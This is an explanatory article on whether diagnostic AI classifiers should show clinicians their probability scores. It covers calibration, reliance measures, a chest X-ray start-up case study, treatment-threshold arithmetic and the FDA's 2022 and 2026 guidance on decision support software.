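# Showing or hiding an AI system's confidence from clinicians

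## What a diagnostic classifier calculates and what its users see

Diagnostic AI systems detect signs of disease in medical data, most often in images such as chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin. Most are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". To do this, a classifier calculates an output score for each finding, a number between 0 and 1 (0 and 100 in some products) that rises as the finding becomes more likely. Many products do not display this score. The clinician instead sees a label, an outline on the image, a colour or a severity grade, and then makes the decision. In Britain's National Health Service, the professional who reviews a chest X-ray with such software always makes the final reporting decision, according to *Information about the technologies* from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and devices for the service.

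Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether clinicians would do better if they could see the system's confidence score. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people use "confidence", "probability" and "trust" to mean several different things.

### From the X-ray to the screen

hChestXR, a product of the Turkish company Hevi AI, analyzes chest X-rays. It calculates a separate score from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, according to *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an evaluation of the product against an emergency physician. The findings include consolidation (lung tissue full of fluid or pus, as in pneumonia), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). One X-ray can score high on several findings, and the scores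 need not add up to 100.

The software then reports a finding as present if its score is above a threshold, which Hevi AI fixed at 50. Suppose our patient's X-ray scores 84 for consolidation, 47 for effusion and 3 for pneumothorax. The radiologist sees a mark over the consolidation and nothing for the other two findings, so the screen doesn't show that effusion scored close to the threshold and pneumothorax far below it. Even the researchers who evaluated the product had no access to scores of 50 or less.

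An interface that shows only "present" also hides differences between cases above the threshold. *Uncertainty and confidence in medical imaging AI*, by the radiology software company Harrison.ai, points out that cases just over the threshold are less likely to be positive than cases with higher scores. It argues that seeing the score should help users decide whether to believe the prediction.

Thresholds also vary between products. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* (2024) gives the recommended thresholds for two chest X-ray products: 15 out of 100 for INSIGHT CXR, from the Korean company Lunit, and 0.5 out of 1 for qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so choosing one requires judging whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse.

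Many products are ensembles, in which several models, trained on slightly different data, each score the image and the software combines the results. The software can also calculate the spread between the models' scores, but it rarely shows users this spread, and a single percentage can't convey it. According to Harrison.ai, a low score with a narrow spread suggests an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, while a wide spread, even around a high score, suggests that the models have seen too few similar cases.

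### What an interface can show

The common displays differ a good deal in how much certainty they carry.

- A flag or a label carries almost none. Lunit's triage product puts either "flag" or a blank beside an X-ray in the radiologist's worklist, according to the regulatory summary that Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces on its site. The user learns which side of the threshold the score fell on, and nothing about the distance.
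- An outline shows where the finding is. The same line can surround a lesion that barely crossed the threshold and one that scored 99.
- A heat map may or may not carry certainty. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023), the colour of Lunit's heat map stood for the score, from blue for low to red for high. Other heat maps mark the pixels that weighed most in the calculation, which is a different matter.
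- A category in words carries coarse certainty. BoneView, a fracture detector from the French company Gleamer, draws a dashed box for "Doubt" at scores of 50 to 89% and a solid box for "Positive" from 90% up, as *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* (2024) describes.
- A severity grade ("mild", "severe") carries no certainty at all. It describes how bad the disease is, on the assumption that it is there.
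- A percentage carries the most, provided that the user knows what it is a percentage of. A position on a scale does similar work: Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed dermatologists the AI's advice on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", so that one mark gave both the label and its certainty.
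- A ranked list of diagnoses gives an order. Without percentages beside the names, a first choice at 0.95 looks the same as a first choice at 0.30.

### Three quantities that users confuse

A clinician who sees "92%" beside a finding could take it for the probability that the patient has the disease, the probability that the system's label is right, or the severity of the disease.

If a classifier calculates a 0.08 probability of cancer and that number is accurate, 8 of every 100 patients with this score have cancer. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all of them "benign", which is right for the other 92. The interface can therefore print "cancer: 8%" or "benign: 92% confidence". If *p* is the probability of cancer, confidence in the label is *p* when the label is "cancer" and 1 − *p* when the label is "benign". The two displays are arithmetically equivalent, but 92% confidence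 in "benign" sounds reassuring, while a doctor might well order a biopsy for an 8% chance of cancer. If the interface shows only "92%", a user could make the much worse mistake of reading it as the cancer risk.

If the developer then lowers the threshold to 0.05 to miss fewer cancers, the same patient's score is still 0.08, but the label becomes "suspicious for cancer". Confidence in the label, meaning the probability that it is right, falls from 92% to 8%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

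Severity varies independently of both. A thin rim of air at the top of a lung can be unmistakable and score 0.98 but be clinically minor, while a tumour half hidden behind the heart might score 0.2 and be lethal. If a display shows high scores in red, a reader can mistake a red patch for severe pneumonia.

DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, has separate codes for the first two quantities. "Probability of cancer" is the likelihood that a finding is cancerous, and "Certainty of Finding" is the likelihood that the finding is of the type the software identified. A program could report near-certainty that a spot on a mammogram is a cluster of calcium deposits and still give a low probability of cancer. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, includes both codes in one of its published lists.

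Products do not always keep to the distinction, and some scores fit none of the three categories. Hologic's *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD* (2024) explains the scores from its mammography software, Genius AI Detection. The software gives each suspicious lesion a score of up to 100 and gives the whole examination the highest of its lesions' scores. The company warns that neither score is a probability of malignancy. The lesion score is closer to a ranking against proven cancers in a reference database, and a score near 100 means the lesion looks more suspicious than most of them. Hologic estimates that about 1 in 35 women (roughly 3%) with a score of 80 has cancer.

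The gap between 80 and 3% exists mostly because cancer is rare among women who are screened. Of every 100,000 American women screened, about 510 have breast cancer, and 164 of those (32.1%) would score between 76 and 100. Only 4.3% of the 99,490 women without cancer would score that high, but that is still about 4,300 false alarms. So about 1 in 27 women who score that high has cancer.

But the regulatory summary for this product, also on Innolitics's site, calls the lesion numbers "confidence scores" for "Certainty of Findings". Intelerad's *Displaying CAD Marks on Mammography Images*, a manual for image-viewing software, describes the percentage from a rival product, ProFound AI, as the system's confidence that the findings are malignant. A radiologist who works at two hospitals with different products could see an 80 at both and would need to read the manuals to know what each maker meant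 by it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Hologic's figure of 1 in 35 comes from grouping cases with similar scores and counting how many have the disease. The same test works for any score. A score is calibrated if it matches the proportion of cases that have the disease, so about 70% of cases scored 70% should have it.

The table shows the test applied to two imaginary models that score the same 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. The rows group the patients by score, from lowest to highest.

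| Patients in group | Patients with pneumonia | Observed frequency | Average score, model A | Average score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 150 | 45 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% | 97% |

Model A is calibrated. Model B's probabilities are far too high. Of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, only 30% have it. But if both models rank all 1,000 patients in the same order, they are equally good at discrimination, the ability to score patients who have a disease above patients who do not.

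The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one without in which the patient with the disease has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both models in the table have an AUC of about 0.87 (treating patients in the same row as ties). Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can rank patients perfectly and still give wrong percentages. If every patient with pneumonia scored 0.6 and every patient without it scored 0.5, the AUC would be 1, while the true frequencies behind those scores would be 100% and 0%. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 patients the average risk, 18.8%, would be calibrated in the sense of the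 table but could not distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. In a test on 2 million patients, they had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. Using NICE Framingham, they would select 206, nearly twice as many, despite its slightly higher AUC.

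Calibration also depends on where a model is used. A model developed in a university hospital, where disease is common, may overestimate risk in a district hospital, where it is rarer. Overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data, pushes scores too far towards 0 and 1. Statisticians detect this with the calibration slope, which should equal 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for coronary artery disease that was built on patients from 18 European and American centres and had a slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to fit the observed frequencies, can often correct such errors.

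Checking calibration requires scores from many patients, and one suggested minimum is 200 with the disease and 200 without. A developer who withholds the scores from clinicians may also be withholding them from researchers who could check them. The evaluation of hChestXR contains no calibration analysis because the researchers could not see the lower half of the scale.

### Trust and reliance

A calibrated percentage could still leave users' decisions unchanged or make them worse, so its effect on users must be measured separately. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, which researchers have often conflated. Trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance is whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaire items such as "I believe in the system", while reliance can be observed in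 people's decisions.

Trust in a system and reliance on its advice can occur separately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A radiologist can also think highly of a program and overrule it on a particular X-ray. In Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far participants moved towards the AI's advice. So a finding that clinicians trust a system more when it shows percentages is weak evidence about how they will use it.

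The AI's advice is sometimes wrong, so more reliance on it is not always better either. Overreliance means following wrong advice, underreliance means rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. To measure these, researchers usually ask a person for a decision, show them the AI's advice, and ask again. Here are 100 invented yes-or-no decisions by one clinician.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Count | Outcome |
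|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Agreement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Clinician rightly switches |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Clinician rightly holds firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Shared error |

The two usual measures come from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often the clinician switched when their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right, which is 12 / (12 + 8) = 60% here. Relative self-reliance is how often the clinician kept their initial answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, which is 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

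Both measures leave out the 68 cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whose judgement the clinician was relying on. An older, simpler method includes them and counts every wrong final decision after wrong advice as overreliance. That gives 11 of 20 here, or 55%, compared with 3 of 12, or 25%, when those cases are left out. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used each approach, so "overreliance" can refer to quite different fractions in different papers.

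The clinician was right 72 times alone and 81 times with advice, and the AI was right 80 times. Always following the AI would therefore have given 80 correct decisions, only one fewer than the clinician made with advice, with relative AI reliance of 100% and relative self-reliance of zero. An ideal user, who chose the right answer whenever either the clinician or the AI had it, would have reached 92. A confidence display might help with those 11 further cases if the confidence shown tends to be high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the AI's errors are random and nothing marks them out, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average.

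Real clinicians can be much more stubborn than the invented one. Küper and colleagues recorded relative AI reliance of 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and relative self-reliance of 85.6% (487 of 569) among dermatologists. The dermatologists resisted most of the bad advice but also most of the good advice, so the high self-reliance figure alone would have looked like skill.

These measures need a first decision, made before the person sees the software's output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for one, but clinicians often don't have to make one in ordinary practice. Radiologists, for example, can use Hologic's software while they are reading the mammogram, before they have formed their own opinion. Researchers who study that way of working have to measure accuracy instead, or how often the clinician's decision agrees with the software's.

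## LungX: a chest X-ray product that showed severity but not probability

Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, followed a Nordic start-up that was still deciding what its product should show on screen, whereas experiments on reliance start from a finished screen. The company had about 20 full-time employees and already sold software for brain MRI scans. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it developed a second product, for chest X-rays, to help hospitals judge how ill their COVID-19 patients were and plan their resources. The researchers call this product LungX.

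Over six months they held nine interviews with seven employees: the chief executive, the chief technology officer, two developers, the product owner, the clinical operations officer and a medical annotator, who marked findings on the training images. They also read the user manual and meeting minutes. They interviewed no users, because no hospital had yet tested LungX. The study is therefore evidence about how a developer designs a screen, and the staff's statements about clinicians' reactions were predictions.

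### What LungX calculated and what it displayed

LungX looks for six findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), fractures, lesions, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, and edema (fluid in the lung tissue) or consolidation. Only the last, edema or consolidation, is related to COVID-19. One neural network detects all six. If it finds edema or consolidation, a second network divides the lungs into 12 zones and a third outlines the cloudy areas. The severity score is the number of affected zones, from 0 to 12.

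LungX has two screens. One lists all patients, each with a short summary such as "Indication of lesion" and a red, yellow or green triage mark for high, medium or low urgency. Each clinic sets the urgency of each finding and severity score, and a patient with several findings gets the most urgent category that applies. The other screen shows one patient's X-ray beside a table that marks each of the six findings as present or absent. When the user selects a finding, a red box appears around the suspicious area.

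Neither screen shows how probable a finding is. Users would see only "present" or "absent" for each finding, although the company had the probabilities. In a test on 200 COVID-19 patients, the team combined LungX's "classification probabilities" with age and the severity score to predict which patients would need a breathing tube (AUC 0.70) or die (AUC 0.80).

The table of findings also did not show how much better the network was at detecting some findings than others. On a public set of X-rays, its AUC was 0.89 for pneumothorax but only 0.70 for atelectasis, and a user would see the same "present" for both. The company dropped two of the six findings from the version that hospitals were going to test because the network did not perform well enough on them.

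### What the staff said about the interface

Gerlings and colleagues do not describe any single decision to withhold the probability. The staff explained why they wanted a simple interface in general. The same reasons may have kept the probability off the screen, but this is an inference.

One reason was that the company wanted results that users could interpret quickly, without "unnecessary noise". The researchers add that a colour is arguably easier than a number for a clinician to take in under stress.

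The product owner was more worried about misreading. They thought the boxes were easy to understand, because a finding is either there or not, but that users could mistake a number for a measure of how widespread the finding was. They also found risk hard to communicate, especially when clinical information was involved. The chief technology officer said that a radiologist who is told there is a 95% probability of an effusion will ask why, so the software has to show where it is. That is a good reason to have boxes, but the screen could have shown the percentage as well.

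Fear of misreading doesn't fully explain the missing probability either, since the company did display the severity score, which the staff considered harder to interpret than the boxes. It planned to address this with training sessions and an explanation in the manual. At one hospital, radiologists were already scoring X-rays by hand because the intensive care doctors wanted something quantifiable to follow their patients' progress. Gerlings and colleagues mention no hospital that asked for a probability. Demand may explain why the company showed the severity score but not the probability.

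Employees consistently asked for a display of the model's certainty, and it was on the company's roadmap, so the company seems to have only postponed it. The medical annotator, a young doctor, wanted to know the threshold at which the model calls an image abnormal, to use in their own decisions. (They would have needed the score too, to see how far it was from the threshold.) The annotator also said that they would feel more confident in a finding if LungX agreed with them, but worried that less experienced doctors might trust it too much to get a second opinion. The researchers thought that showing a score could make young doctors more critical, but risked cluttering the interface.

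### Arguments for leaving the number out

The argument from misreading is that clinicians are bad at probabilities, so they will misread a percentage on a screen, and that a misread percentage does more harm than showing no percentage.

There is good evidence that clinicians are bad at estimating probabilities. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same among 414 doctors in Istanbul, in scenarios that included pneumonia and breast cancer screening. Both surveys asked clinicians for their own estimates, so neither tested how well they interpret a probability that software gives them. Clinicians who overestimate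 might benefit most from seeing an accurate probability.

*Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct reasons to expect misreading. One mammography program scores images from 1 to 10 and another uses percentages, so a radiologist may have to switch between scales several times a day. After a software update, a finding that scored 3 last year may score 2 this year. Radiologists may also use different thresholds, with one recommending a biopsy from a score of 2 and another only from 3. The name "severity score" can mislead too, because many scores called that in radiology express how likely a disease is. LungX's score measures extent, but a radiologist used to likelihood scores could easily take 9 out of 12 for a high probability.

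The weak step is the last one, because users can misread colours and words too. Bernstein and colleagues point out that 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness, and LungX's triage marks were red, yellow and green. As for words, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, gave 20 Dutch radiologists a prototype that classified lung nodules as benign or malignant, with low, medium or high confidence. "High" confidence in "malignant" meant a 38% chance that the nodule was malignant. "Low" confidence in "benign" meant a 94% chance that it was benign. A low-confidence label could therefore be right far more often than a high-confidence one. The prototype displayed the percentages as well, so an attentive radiologist could notice this, which would have been impossible with the words alone.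 (All 20 radiologists saw the confidence ratings, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.)

Bernstein and colleagues suggest displaying error rates from the hospital's own past cases beside the score, rather than removing the score. In their example, 98% of patients with a score of 0.2 or higher have no breast cancer, while 0.24% of patients with a lower score do have it. Cancer is therefore about eight times as common in the higher-scoring group (2% compared with 0.24%), but still rare. They present their suggestion as a hypothesis and propose an experiment to test it. One drawback is that the 2% is an average over everyone who scores 0.2 or higher, including patients who score 0.9, so the risk at exactly 0.2 is probably lower. A calibrated probability would give the risk for the patient's own score.

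Another argument is that high numbers make clinicians stop looking. Smith-Elion, a vice-president at the health data company Arcadia, argues in *The hidden dangers of AI confidence scores in healthcare* that a user who reads "95%" may assume there is no need to investigate further and miss another diagnosis. This is plausible, but it is equally plausible with a label. If certainty discourages checking, a label that says only "present" might discourage it even in doubtful cases.

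Health Education England, then the body responsible for training staff in England's health service, interviewed people about clinicians' confidence in AI. Some interviewees thought clinicians would take a prediction without a probability at face value, while others thought clinicians would trust it too little because it lacked nuance.

The most practical objection to showing percentages is clutter. Percentages for all six findings would add six numbers to every patient's LungX results, and Bernstein and colleagues expect a mixture of scoring systems to increase radiologists' mental workload. Some of Health Education England's interviewees preferred a decisive recommendation to a probability, and wanted the software to give no opinion if it was too uncertain. But better design could solve much of this problem. LungX already hid its boxes until the user selected a finding, and it could have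 done the same with the percentages.

### Arguments for showing it

All the LungX interviewees stressed that the software was only an aid and that the radiologist was responsible for the diagnosis, though legal responsibility is a separate matter. If the radiologist is responsible, they need to know how much weight to give the software's advice. The annotator pointed out that they could ask a colleague why he suspected pneumonia, but could not ask the network.

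*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports similar concerns from interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands. One asked how doctors could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision they had not reached themselves, even if they trusted the device. Interviewees also said that seeing a model's certainty would make its predictions more trustworthy and easier to use.

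This evidence of what clinicians want comes from a small group recruited through networking and word of mouth. The researchers did not test whether a certainty score improved decisions. Three of the eight clinicians who discussed the question said they would automatically trust a device once it had been tested and approved, as they trust laboratory equipment, but I would not read that as an argument for labels.

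 Laboratories usually send doctors the measured value with a normal range beside it, so doctors who trust the equipment still see the number.

The case for a warning is that junior doctors are less likely to notice when the software is wrong. The product owner also expected LungX's list of findings to be most useful to them, for example in emergency departments, because radiologists find the common problems quickly anyway. Health Education England's interviewees warned that junior doctors may accept the software's predictions uncritically, and some of the Dutch clinicians worried about colleagues who will develop their expertise while using these systems. A "55%" beside "lesion" could prompt a junior doctor to call someone more experienced.

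The warning works only if the software's mistakes tend to have low scores. Health Education England cautions that AI can give wrong answers with high confidence, especially about patients unlike those in its training data. Its example is a lung tumour detector trained without X-rays of patients who have had part of a lung removed. If such a detector gave a wrong answer with a score of 95%, the score would wrongly reassure the junior doctor. Health Education England describes a separate check that alerts users to unusual images, and it wants developers to demonstrate good calibration before clinicians rely on displayed probabilities.

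According to the same research, clinicians who are short of time and at the limits of their expertise may prefer a decisive answer. But they are often the people who most need the warning.

### One score, two decisions

The remaining argument for showing the score is that the right threshold depends on what is at stake for the patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

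Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the mathematics. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treatment brings a benefit of *pB* and a harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when

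*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. The greater the benefit compared with the harm, the lower the threshold.

Two hypothetical patients have X-rays that score 0.3 for pneumonia, and each patient's actual chance of having it is 30%. Patient A has a weak immune system and could die of untreated pneumonia. Patient B is young and healthy, can easily come back tomorrow, and has reacted badly to antibiotics before. The units of benefit and harm are arbitrary.

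| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of treating pneumonia (*B*) | 9 | 3 |
| Harm of treating without pneumonia (*H*) | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold, *H* / (*H* + *B*) | 10% | 40% |
| Total benefit if 100 such patients get treatment | 30 × 9 = 270 | 30 × 3 = 90 |
| Total harm if 100 such patients get treatment | 70 × 1 = 70 | 70 × 2 = 140 |
| Net result | +200 | −50 |

The doctor should treat patient A and not patient B. But software that shows only "present" or "absent" gives both the same label at any threshold, because their scores are identical. At a threshold of 0.5 both are "absent", and at 0.2 both are "present". Letting each clinic choose its own threshold would help with differences between hospitals, but not with differences between two patients on the same ward.

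Doctors also have more than two options. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, order a test between them, and treat without further testing above the higher one. A probability of 30% could fall in any of these three ranges, depending on the patient and the test, so a label with two values can't distinguish them.

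Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a more realistic case with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure the harm of each outcome as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which they put at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that is detected and treated, and 5 for surgery on a benign tumour. The benefit of detecting a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the risk threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

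A developer who wanted the fewest wrong labels would choose a cutoff of 31%. That choice treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. It would raise the share of women without cancer whom the model classifies correctly from 61% to 85%, but lower the share of cancers it catches from 98% to 88%. The model would label a woman with a 30% risk "low-risk", although her risk is five times the level at which intervention becomes worthwhile.

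One objection is that nobody knows this precisely how much harm each kind of error does. Wynants and colleagues agree that reliable figures are rare, and add that the harm varies from place to place. A false alarm does more harm where waiting lists are long, for instance, because it delays care for someone else. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) also describes uncertainty about thresholds as pervasive in fields such as healthcare. But labels have the same problem, since a developer has to choose a threshold before knowing anything about the patient.

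A better objection is that doctors may not use the score the way the formula assumes. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold model, because its thresholds look implausibly different from those doctors use in practice. LungX's score also came from the image alone, without the patient's age, symptoms or blood tests, so a doctor would have to adjust it before comparing it with any threshold. A badly calibrated score could also mislead. If only 5% of patients with a score of 0.3 had pneumonia, treating 100 patients like patient A would bring a benefit of 45 and a harm of 95.

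Wynants and colleagues also accept that categories work better in triage and emergencies, where there is little time to deliberate. One of LungX's jobs was to help decide which patient to see first, and a colour is probably enough for that. A probability would be most useful on the screen with the six findings, which informs decisions about a single patient.

### Two other developers' positions

Smith-Elion has chosen not to display confidence levels in the AI products he designs. He is concerned in large part with language models that summarize patients' records or suggest diagnoses and billing codes, whose confidence scores may not match true likelihoods. He also writes that confidence scores usually come from a statistical confidence interval, but an image classifier does not produce its output score that way. His article is an opinion piece first published in MedCity News through a programme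 open to any contributor.

Harrison.ai, by contrast, favours showing the score. In *Uncertainty and confidence in medical imaging AI*, the company expects that displaying uncertainty correctly will make users more accurate, but it cites no experiment. It also warns that the design problem is hard, that many vendors overlook it and that many users understand it poorly.

The two positions are closer than they look. Instead of a confidence score, Smith-Elion suggests showing a ranked list of diagnoses, or how often similar predictions have been accurate in a particular population. The second is very nearly a calibrated probability. A percentage that the developer had checked against local patients would address his complaint about unvalidated numbers, but not his fear that a clinician who sees 95% will stop looking.

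## Device rules and legal liability as reasons to show or withhold a risk score

Smith-Elion and Harrison.ai both argue from what they think is good for clinicians, but a developer may also have legal reasons to hide a risk score. In the United States, displaying the score could make the software a regulated medical device. A score saved in a patient's record could also become evidence against a doctor who overrode it.

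### When US law treats software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many of them need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

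1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
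4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device regardless of what it displays. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that ranks possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image, and the example does not mention a score. This law therefore gives the developers of LungX and hChestXR no reason to hide the tools' probabilities. The incentive to hide a number can only affect tools that work from health records.

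A small difference in what a program does can determine whether the FDA enforces device requirements. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce them for a program that takes a radiologist's findings and proposes a report with a specific diagnosis, but it does if the same program also analyzes the image to produce those findings.

### How the FDA's view of risk scores changed

In its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. To meet it, software could offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A risk probability or score for a specific disease counted as a specific output. The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It thought users would be more likely to accept a single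 answer without looking at other information than to accept the first item on a list.

The FDA's policy on risk scores gave developers some reason to leave the number out, but removing it alone did not avoid regulation if the program still gave a single diagnosis. If a program used symptoms and blood tests to calculate a 12% probability of heart failure, deleting "12%" would not have been enough, because the FDA treated a message that the patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease in the same way. The developer would have had to replace the single answer with a list of possible diagnoses.

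Under a literal reading of the guidance, adding a percentage to each diagnosis on that list might have made the program a device again, because each percentage is a risk probability for a specific disease. The guidance did not discuss such a list, but on this reading the safest display was a ranked list without percentages. The law firm Frier Levitt reports a related criticism, that the FDA was forcing developers to make tools offer artificial choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option.

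The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The new version drops the sentence about risk scores, as the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. A specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements.

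The FDA's first example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another program estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. In the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that the policy covers a single risk score where giving one is clinically appropriate.

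The table compares the two versions. The first three rows assume that the software uses only health records and meets the other criteria.

| What the software shows | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatment options | Not a device | Not a device |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the future | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if a single score is clinically appropriate |
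| "May exhibit signs" of a disease | Device | Sentence deleted; depends on whether a single output is clinically appropriate |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Any finding or score from a chest X-ray | Device | Device |

The 24-hour prediction remains a device because a doctor who must act quickly has too little time to review the basis for it. Software that uses patient records to detect sepsis and raise an alarm is also a device, partly for the same reason. The developer can't avoid regulation by showing a red light instead of a percentage.

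Even when clinicians have time to think, companies still have a small incentive to avoid risk scores. A ranked list that meets all four criteria is not legally a device, whereas a single risk score depends on the FDA's choice not to enforce. The FDA Law Blog notes that the FDA could reverse that choice, so a cautious company might still prefer the list.

The fourth criterion gives developers a reason to disclose more. The FDA recommends that they describe the algorithm, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and that the software alert the user to missing or corrupted data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that uses the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation. But the FDA's recommendations for this criterion do not include showing a confidence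 score, and the 2026 version adds that developers should avoid information overload.

### Two kinds of device with categorical outputs

Products that are devices in any case may still have regulatory reasons to show a category instead of a number. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorized it in April 2018 for use without a specialist to interpret the images. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it reports either that it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or that the result is negative and the patient should be screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

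The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, reports a trial at ten primary care sites with fully analyzable results for 819 patients. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). It wrongly flagged the other 65, so 238 patients received the same "refer" result, although some presumably scored much closer to the threshold than others.

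In a smaller test, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each. IDx-DR gave the same result all ten times for 23 of them. The other patient had nine negative results and one positive. A score might have shown that this patient was a borderline case, which a single negative result could not show.

There is still a good case for two categories here. The previous section's argument for showing a score was that doctors need different thresholds for different patients. IDx-DR's users in primary care mostly choose between referring the patient now and screening again later, and a referral leads to an examination rather than a risky treatment. A score could help a doctor decide to bring a borderline patient back in six months instead of twelve, but that benefit is much smaller than that of avoiding unnecessary chemotherapy.

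The rules for this type of device allow a score but do not require one, since the labelling must state whether the output is "qualitative or quantitative". The developer must test performance "across the range of available device outcomes" and summarize it for each output, with confidence intervals. Two outputs are easier to test than a scale from 0 to 100, so this requirement may discourage developers from displaying a scale.

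Radiology triage software alerts clinicians to urgent images so they can look at those first. Its regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, which FindLaw reproduces, defines it as software that does not mark or point to any particular part of the image, so it cannot outline the suspected disease. The regulation does not mention a score, so it does not require or explicitly prohibit one.

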